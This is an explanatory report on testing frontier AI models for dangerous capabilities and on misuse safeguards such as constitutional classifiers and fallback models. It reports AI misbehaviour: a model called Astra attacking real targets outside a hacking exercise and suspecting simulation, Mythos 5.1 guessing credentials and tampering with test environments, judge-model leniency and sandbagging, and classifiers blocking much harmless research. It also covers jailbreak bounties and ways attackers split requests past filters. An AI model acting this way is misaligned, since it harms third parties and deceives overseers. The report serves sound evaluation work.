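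| Deployment simulation | Misbehaviour in ordinary use, and how common it is | Building the system once, and access to private records | No coverage of new kinds of use |

Deployment simulation is the best of these for forecasting everyday problems, but it is poor at finding rare ones. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make only once a model can fulfil them, so they are least useful when a new model is much more capable than the last, which is when a developer most needs a warning. An audit can cover such cases because researchers can write scenarios for things that have never happened, but they have to think of those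 scenarios first.

Outside researchers can run Petri on any model they can query, but they don't have OpenAI's records. Williams and colleagues tried the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, still good enough for a rough comparison of models. Developers use specialised attacker models, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, to find ways past a safeguard.

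### When the judge is wrong

All these searches produce far more material than people can read, so they depend on AI judges. Lu and colleagues asked people to check the tasks GPT-4o wrote and the scores it gave. The people considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. GPT-4o's scores agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.86, a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o was slightly too generous, and agreement dropped on the hardest tasks.

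One answer that Lu and colleagues present as surprisingly good spatial reasoning shows how an error in a plausible answer can go unnoticed. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object based on its front, side and top views, and the side view was a rectangle with a triangle on top. It called the object a square pyramid, 3 units from base to apex but 5 units tall in total, and never mentioned the block underneath that would explain the other 2 units.

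Gupta and colleagues compared AI judges for Bloom with their own scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and the next best judge reached 0.75. Opus agreed with people most reliably when a behaviour was clearly present or absent. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each, and the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of these two models. A researcher who measures a new behaviour would need to check the judge again. Repeating the judgment is only a limited check. Claude judges almost always gave a transcript the same score five times in a row, but a judge can make the same mistake each time.

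Auditing a model with a related one adds another risk. In Anthropic's September audit, Mythos 5 was both an investigator and the judge of its successor. If both models accept the same bad excuse, the transcript gets a good score. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first model to do so since Opus 4.7. Mythos 5.1 didn't judge this audit, but the finding is a reason not to make it the only judge of the next audit.

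Models from different developers can partly fill one another's gaps, as when Claude generated tasks that GPT-4o had not. But a poor investigator model can make the model it tests look better than it is. In one Bloom experiment, GPT-5 barely brought out a trait that other investigators exposed easily.

Deployment simulation has a subtler version of the problem. Because the developer uses the same grader before and after release, a grader that misses a certain kind of lie will miss it both times. The forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low.

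### Confirming a finding

Testers should first run the scenario again. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some nearly always produced the behaviour, some almost never did, and the rest varied a lot from run to run. A single transcript from one of those varied scenarios might or might not show the behaviour. A badly worded task can also cause a failure, so a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

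Changing the wording of a scenario shows what a model's behaviour depends on. The AI Security Institute used a version of Petri to give Astra very difficult simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra carried out attacks outside the exercise, such as trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project, in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Much of the problem was therefore that Astra treated anything not forbidden as allowed. Developers can reduce this by stating limits clearly, though the two remaining cases show that clear instructions are not enough. Anthropic similarly varied a whistleblowing scenario one feature at a time and found that three features mattered consistently: how much freedom the model had, whether the company's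 leaders were involved, and how serious the wrongdoing was.

People then need to read the transcripts, because a score may not show why the model acted as it did. In the institute's exercises, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the results are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results.

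A behaviour can still occur in deployment when testing finds no cases of it. In the replay of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received no flags at the highest severity, which covers behaviour that is part of a broader harmful plan. If the true rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, or 1 in 18,000 here. A rate just below that could still have produced no flags, and would mean about 55 cases a day across a million daily tasks. The calculation also assumes that the monitor catches every case.

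In the first transcripts from training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic staff noticed that some computer-use exercises showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for logging in with guessed credentials. They built a separate test from exercises that had not shown this fault in training, and found that all their models tried to guess credentials every time. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tampered with its environment in more serious ways. Anthropic then audited every computer-use exercise, found that about half either rewarded cheating or made it possible, and withdrew those from future training until it could improve them.

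Anthropic had tested new exercises before using them, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find the loopholes. It also hadn't rechecked old exercises after improving its tests. It has since found that weaker models can find more of these loopholes in advance when given much more computing time and better prompts.

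## Measuring how far a dangerous capability goes

After a search turns up a worrying ability, testers have to find out how strong it is. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure can mean either that the model lacks it or that the testers gave it the wrong tools, too little time or a badly worded request. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from cybersecurity in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one team's test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When another team built better software around the same model, the model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A developer that relied on the first result would have prepared for a much weaker attacker.

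### Getting a model's best performance

Elicitation is meant to close that gap. Testers usually start with a helpful-only model, which has had its refusals removed, because a refusal looks like a failure in the final score and the Frontier Model Forum points out that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals. The removal isn't always complete. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks.

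A model's test results also depend on its tools and computing time. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a model normally gets two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In a second version, it gets 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports on an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the second version. Anthropic changed all three conditions at once, so the results don't show how much each one helped, but the standard version clearly understated what the model could do.

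Repeated attempts can make a rare success almost certain. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A tester who tries the same model only eight times has an 85% chance of seeing only failures.

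Attempts are often not independent, because the same obstacle can make all of them fail. If a model always solves 2% of tasks and never solves the rest, its success rate is 2% whether it gets one attempt at each task or 100. Real results tend to fall between this case and full independence. In a set of prompt injection attacks on Fable 5 that Anthropic reports, an attacker succeeded 0.6% of the time with one attempt and 6.5% of the time with 15. Independent attempts would have raised the second figure to about 8.6%. The formula for independent attempts can also give too low a figure, since an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance the next time.

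Repeated attempts also help only if the attacker can tell when one has worked. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in worked, while a novice in a laboratory may need weeks to find out.

Expert prompting is harder to standardise. When Anthropic's STEM fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with Mythos 5.1, they had to draw on their scientific training to ask questions that got useful answers. A novice would probably get less from the model, and a team of weapons specialists might get more. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises testers to match their effort to what a realistic attacker could manage. It also suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, because users keep finding better techniques after a release. A model may also underperform on purpose, and better prompting may not overcome this.

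### From exam questions to laboratory work

Answers to knowledge questions are the easiest evidence to collect. Testers can run thousands of questions automatically and easily compare scores between models. METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But answering a question about a failed experiment is much easier than getting the experiment to work.

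Realistic tasks are closer to the actual work. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. Specialists have to write such tasks, and automatic grading becomes less reliable as the answers become more open-ended. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past DNA manufacturers' security checks. The test's grading may reject designs that would work and accept ones that would not.

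Expert probing can catch errors that a fixed test misses, such as a fatal flaw in a plausible plan. Specialists spend hours or days trying to get a model's help with a whole project, then rate that help. Their time is scarce, and their ratings can differ widely. Two of the chemistry experts who probed Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third expert gave it zero.

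None of these methods measures uplift, which is how much better people do with a model's help than without it. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group that works without the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

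That is strong evidence of uplift on written problems, but the assisted novices still got only about 17% right, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. An automated test can therefore overestimate what a novice will get from a model, even when it underestimates what an expert could get.

An uplift trial in a physical laboratory is the most realistic and most expensive option. A trial that covers a long sequence of steps depends less on experts correctly guessing which step is hardest.

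### The 2025 laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use both the models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

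The participants then worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks imitated the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

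The team's preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). Four of the 77 people with models managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without them, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

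The intervals are this wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. When the team broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models was ahead on 21. After seeing the data, the team added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as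 likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models were less useful in practice than the participants expected. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models lowered their estimate of how much the models helped, while people without models became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* contrasts the trial with a study in which non-experts using a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. The two results are compatible because a novice needs more than a workable plan. The trial also left out several of the things a novice needs, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project.

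### What the trial implies about newer models

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make laboratory work easy for novices, but much weaker evidence about late-2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one part of the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method of joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. This part didn't require tacit knowledge, the practical skill that a novice can't pick up from text, which many people had blamed for the poor results. The original analysis counted 56 participants with models as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used both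 the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

Bad advice from the models was partly responsible, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The newer models also cope better with badly written questions. If all 60 people who requested materials had solved the puzzle and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the DNA task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who solved the puzzle may also have been better in the laboratory, and they would still have had to complete the virus task to reach the main outcome. But it shows that we can't assume a null result from 2025 holds for models that give better advice. Only another trial could show how much better novices would now do, and trials like this one take so long to publish that the models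 they test are out of date by then.

Even a reliable measure of uplift would not directly measure risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated finding a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Chemical and biological tests of Mythos 5.1

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic used automated tests and expert probing to decide whether Mythos 5.1 had reached either of two capability thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help with known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed for new weapons. For most of the automated tests, Anthropic set a level at which it would consider the result notable.

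| Automated test | Bears on | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 on each | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past security checks | CB-1 | All five criteria for all ten pathogens, by at least one method | All five criteria for one pathogen |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Better than 75% of 57 skilled people | Reached for both prediction and design |
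| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better, by reasoning alone, than a standard protein model | Reached |

Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold and treated it as though it had. Anthropic did not need a firmer answer because the matching protections were already in place from earlier models.

CB-2 was harder to measure. Mythos 5.1 reached the notable level on both tests, though Anthropic considers the skills they measure necessary but not sufficient for designing new weapons. It therefore relied on biology experts, who gave the model a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models at 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

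The strongest evidence in the other direction came from a defensive exercise. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This is close to CB-2's description of a model that makes up for missing specialists. However, five teams are too few to settle the question, and they did not have to carry out their plans.

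Anthropic decided against CB-2 because of the model's weaknesses. The model rarely had new ideas, made overly optimistic plans, sometimes misrepresented earlier research, and presented guesses about yields and doses as if they were reliable. Some of its errors were tenfold or larger. Users with enough expertise caught such mistakes, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, because a model doesn't replace an expert if a team still needs the expert to check its work.

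Anthropic holds the judgement "with some uncertainty". The experts mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version, which may have had these weaknesses more severely than the released model. Anthropic saw similar problems in the released model, but says the difference between the versions modestly reduces its confidence. It had already called the CB-2 decision for the previous model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. A model below the threshold can still be dangerous, since Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

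### When a test runs out of room

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer distinguish them. Anthropic ran into this problem when it measured whether Mythos 5.1 could run a deceptive influence campaign. Tier 2, the upper level for manipulation in Anthropic's compliance framework, describes a model that can run such a campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build and exploit trust, and change people's beliefs over time.

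The test had two campaigns, each lasting several weeks, in which a helpful-only version of the model used simulated social media accounts and faced obstacles such as account bans. One aimed to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and the other to inflame social divisions. At the highest difficulty, the model's median scores over eight attempts were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. The previous model, Opus 5, had scored 23.5 and 26.

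These scores fell in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. Near the top of the scale, a model that has barely reached the threshold can score about the same as one that is far beyond it. Making the campaign harder would fix this problem. But Claude simulated the targets, so even a harder campaign could not show whether real people would trust the model or keep their new beliefs.

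### Ruling a capability in or out

Failing a test can rule out a capability if nearly every model with that capability would pass, and passing can confirm it if hardly any model without it would pass. Few tests do both for long, and some made-up numbers illustrate why.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could replace a scarce weapons expert. A model with this ability would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 10% of the time. The chance that the model has the ability falls to about 1% if it fails the test and rises to about 70% if it passes.

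Now suppose that, because of poor elicitation, a model with the ability would pass only half the time. A failure then leaves a 12% chance that the model is dangerous, which is far less reassuring. Saturation instead weakens the evidence from a pass. Once models without the ability also pass 90% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 21%, almost where it started. A failure would still be informative, but capable models seldom fail.

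Developers then have to rely on less direct evidence. Anthropic no longer gives much weight to its older automated tests of AI research, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that for Opus 4.6 the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Such a survey can be hard to interpret, because even if only four of the 16 thought the model could do a junior researcher's job, that would be a serious warning. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied on its researchers' daily experience with the model and on the absence of a sustained, AI-driven doubling in the company's pace of progress.

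### How much assurance the tests give

Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers can't establish the limits of a model's capabilities by observing its behaviour alone. When a model completes a task, testers learn that it can do at least that much, but no method can show that they have found the most it can do. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that warning signs will always appear before the danger, since a single improvement could produce both at once.

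*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the more practical objection that companies do too little to elicit their models' capabilities and usually don't explain why strong results should count as evidence of safety. Anthropic's September card partly answers this by listing the weaknesses behind its CB-2 decision, but it doesn't set a threshold for expert ratings as it does for automated tests.

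Someone could also agree with a company's conclusion but think the tests contributed little to it. Much of the confidence in a new model comes from its resemblance to the last one, which caused no catastrophe. That is sensible when each model is only slightly better than its predecessor. After a large jump in ability, the comparison is much weaker evidence, and the company has to rely more on the tests.

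A developer worried about misuse only needs to know what attackers could get from a model, not everything the model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could establish this if the testers were better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Developers have advantages, including helpful-only models and the option of training a model specifically for the dangerous skill. But they lose these advantages if someone steals the model, and even with them they may not match a state's weapons programme. This defence of testing is therefore most convincing when the attackers are novices. It fails for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester brought out.

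A developer can also make up for weak tests by adding safeguards before it has proof that they are needed, as Anthropic did for biology research with Mythos 5 and 5.1. Much of the burden falls on scientists with legitimate questions, and without better measurements nobody can tell how much of that burden is necessary.

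## Choosing safeguards against misuse

Once a developer concludes that a model can help with something dangerous, the choice of response depends largely on whether harmful requests look different from harmless ones. Someone who asks how to scale up production of a nerve agent reveals their purpose, but a criminal hacker and a hired security tester may make the same request. The choice also depends on how much the model adds to what attackers can already get from older models, search engines and ordinary tools.

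| Uncovered capability | Response | What it costs | Whom it stops | Whom it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with plainly harmful requests that adds little to what a search engine offers | Refusal training | Refusals of some harmless requests | People who simply ask | People who have a jailbreak or can retrain the model |
| Help with severe harm, where the wording of a request or answer reveals the purpose | Classifiers | Extra computing, false positives and long work on training data | Most people who rely on known jailbreaks | Skilled attackers with a new jailbreak, and people who split a project into many innocent-looking requests |
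| A skill with good and bad uses, in which the new model far exceeds an older public one | Fallback to the older model | Weaker answers to every flagged request | Attackers who need the new model's extra skill | Attackers for whom the older model is good enough |
| A skill that becomes dangerous through repeated or large-scale use | Identity checks | Privacy, delay and the loss of users who can't or won't prove who they are | Banned users who try to return, and people who fear exposure | People with stolen identities or clean records |
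| A skill that professionals need and attackers want, where both make the same requests | Trusted access | Staff to vet applicants, and the exclusion of small or unknown teams | The unvetted public | A dishonest insider, or a thief with an approved user's account |
| A skill that could do catastrophic harm before any other safeguard is ready | Withholding the capability | All the good that outside users would have done with it | Everyone outside the developer | Users of a rival's equally capable model |

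Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can get past all six safeguards, so the developer has to rely on its ordinary computer security to guard against theft.

### From a test result to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic turns a worrying finding into a filter. The process starts with a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. If tests show that a model could help someone make chemical weapons, the forbidden categories might include acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The allowed categories might include common medicines, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The classifier needs these allowed categories so that it doesn't treat all chemistry as suspect.

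A helpful-only model then writes training requests in every category, with matching answers. Other programs translate and reword them or disguise them with known jailbreak techniques, and a model invents more attacks. The team also adds many ordinary, harmless conversations.

Anthropic used these examples to train two classifiers, one to check requests and one to check answers. The answer classifier gives a new score after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system can therefore stop an answer partway through, and users don't have to wait for a review at the end.

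Finally, the team has to decide what score triggers a block. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of cut-offs for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On longer conversations from WildChat, for example, the system could wrongly refuse at most 0.5% more than a model without classifiers. Lowering the cut-off catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

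The first prototype showed how many ordinary requests a low cut-off can block. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that would work across most harmful requests in the domain. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to sell it.

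A later version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, stopped 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for a model with refusal training alone. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones (0.38%) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These results made the method look practical, but the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype. The best evidence that the method resists attacks therefore comes from a different system than the best evidence that it is practical to use.

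### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

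share of alarms that are real = hc ÷ (hc + (1 − h)f)

Catching more attacks barely changes the share of alarms that are real, because a classifier that caught all 100 attacks would still raise about 5,000 false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would reduce false alarms to about 500, and 16% of all alarms would then be real.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer does next. If the developer bans every flagged user, it punishes thousands of innocent people to catch fewer than a hundred guilty ones. If people review every alarm, at five minutes each, the work takes more than 400 hours per million requests. A slower, more accurate classifier can review the alarms instead, which is practical because it reads only the requests that the first classifier flagged.

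Suppose the second classifier confirms 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for the original first check and for a looser one that catches 99% of harmful requests but flags 5% of harmless ones.

| System | Harmful requests flagged, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 95 | About 5,000 | 2% |
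| First check, then second | 90 | About 50 | 64% |
| Looser first check, then second | 94 | About 500 | 16% |

Adding the second check removes 99% of the false alarms but lets through about five more attacks. Loosening the first check catches most of those attacks, but sends ten times as many requests to the second classifier and produces ten times as many false alarms. The example assumes that harmless requests the first classifier wrongly flags are no more likely than other harmless requests to be flagged by the second. If both classifiers tend to flag a student's question about viruses, the second check will help that student much less than the table suggests.

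### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's newer system uses two checks of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in the old design, which used separate classifiers to read the request and the answer. Attackers could make each look innocent on its own, so the team trained one classifier to read both together. In tests, attackers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt, but the classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

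To reduce computation, the team added a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. The model already computes this activity to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one medium-sized open model, a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and sends the suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and the classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which makes the second check more useful.

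For a month from 1 December 2025, the team ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used about one fortieth as much computation as the single classifier that read everything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals per million requests. If only 100 of the million were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes.

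The paper compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published a year earlier, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The team's own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in testing. The saving in computing is much more impressive, since the new system used 3.5% as much compute as that older design.

The evidence that the newer design protects better is promising but limited. In about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours, attackers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, compared with 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At the older rate, attackers would find about four in 198,000 attempts on average, but chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version with two stages but no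 probe, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a two-stage monitor for biology, but that its first stage checks only whether a conversation is about biology. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted misuse.

### One model in two configurations

Anthropic used this two-stage design when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The two models have identical weights. Fable 5 is for the public and has extra classifiers, some of which are switched off in Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, added variations modelled on the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make widespread abuse possible.

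When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the app tells the user. When a flagged request comes from a developer's own software, the developer gets a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have the older model answer.

Fallback makes a false alarm less harmful, since someone with an innocent question still gets an answer from a good model. It protects best when the fallback model is much worse at the dangerous task. In one test, Mythos 5 turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 in only 8.8%, so falling back to Opus 4.8 removes most of the new model's ability to write such attacks. But when the task was to reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1%, so an attacker who wants only that kind of help loses little.

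The newest weaker model isn't always the right fallback. By September, biology requests to Fable 5 were falling back to the newer Opus 5, but Fable 5.1 still sent cyber requests to Opus 4.8. This was probably because Opus 5 would have given attackers much of the help the classifier was meant to withhold. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 wrote working Firefox attacks in 52.4% of attempts.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of requests that the earlier system refused, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more topics. If a session had 20 requests and each had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, the classifiers would trigger in about 5% of sessions. The rate also varied widely between users. Fable 5 initially sent most biology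 and chemistry questions to the older model, so biologists probably ran into the safeguards far more often than novelists did.

### Blocking too much on purpose

Anthropic knew that Fable 5 would block harmless requests. It had added a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks because they resemble dangerous ones. With a wide margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

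Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the reasons for releasing the model with a less precise classifier. Beneficial and harmful research can be very hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Sophisticated attackers can present dangerous work as ordinary research, and US intelligence agencies believe that several states probably have offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. A more precise classifier would also have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

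The blocks frustrated some users. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

On 7 August Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The team rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not, and Anthropic admits that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

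The size of that reduction suggests that most of the original blocks prevented no harm. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research but hasn't published how much it catches, so outsiders can't tell whether it also misses more dangerous requests than the old one did.

The argument for a wide margin is strongest shortly after launch, when the developer knows little about how people will use the model and a mistake could be catastrophic. It gets weaker as the developer learns which blocks are unnecessary. The margin also does little against some of the attackers who worry Anthropic most. The company's system card for Fable 5 says that a determined and highly sophisticated state would have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. The margin is more useful against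 well-funded groups that can't do this, and against states that haven't tried.

### Redrawing the cyber categories

In cybersecurity, Anthropic has moved the line more than once. An export control directive led it to suspend access to Fable 5 soon after launch, and it brought the model back with new safeguards. Anthropic then published the four categories that its cyber classifiers use:

- Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Examples are ransomware, spyware and sabotage of power or water systems.
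- High-risk dual uses are part of a security professional's normal work but closely resemble an attack, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block these too.
- Low-risk dual uses mostly help defenders. They include finding flaws that other available models could also find. Fable 5 was meant to allow many of these requests, but the safety margin blocked a large share of them.
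- Benign uses include secure coding, fixing known flaws and studying past attacks. Any block here is likely to be a mistake.

Anthropic simplified the rule for finding flaws in Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, but the classifiers still block searches in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't. The updated classifiers also block routine defensive work far less often. Axios reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, though Anthropic kept a wider margin than for Opus 5.

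Test results support Anthropic's new rule, which allows finding software flaws but blocks exploiting them. When Anthropic had its models look for flaws in open-source projects, the new model, Mythos 5.1, found a way to crash 78.7% of the targets, and Opus 5, which is already on sale, found a way to crash 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5. The new model is thus no better than Opus 5 at finding flaws, but much better at exploiting them.

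The rule is weaker for open-source software, because anyone can read its source code. A criminal can use Fable 5.1 to find a flaw in an open-source program and then write the attack by hand or with another tool. Whether the model helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws it finds.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against building rival frontier models, and at first Anthropic did not tell users when it took effect. The company worried about speeding up other developers, who might lack comparable protections. People found a description of the safeguard in the 319-page system card and objected strongly. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about the pace of AI should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it (Quiroz-Gutierrez,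 2026). After the backlash, Anthropic said its AI would tell users when their requests trigger such limits (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

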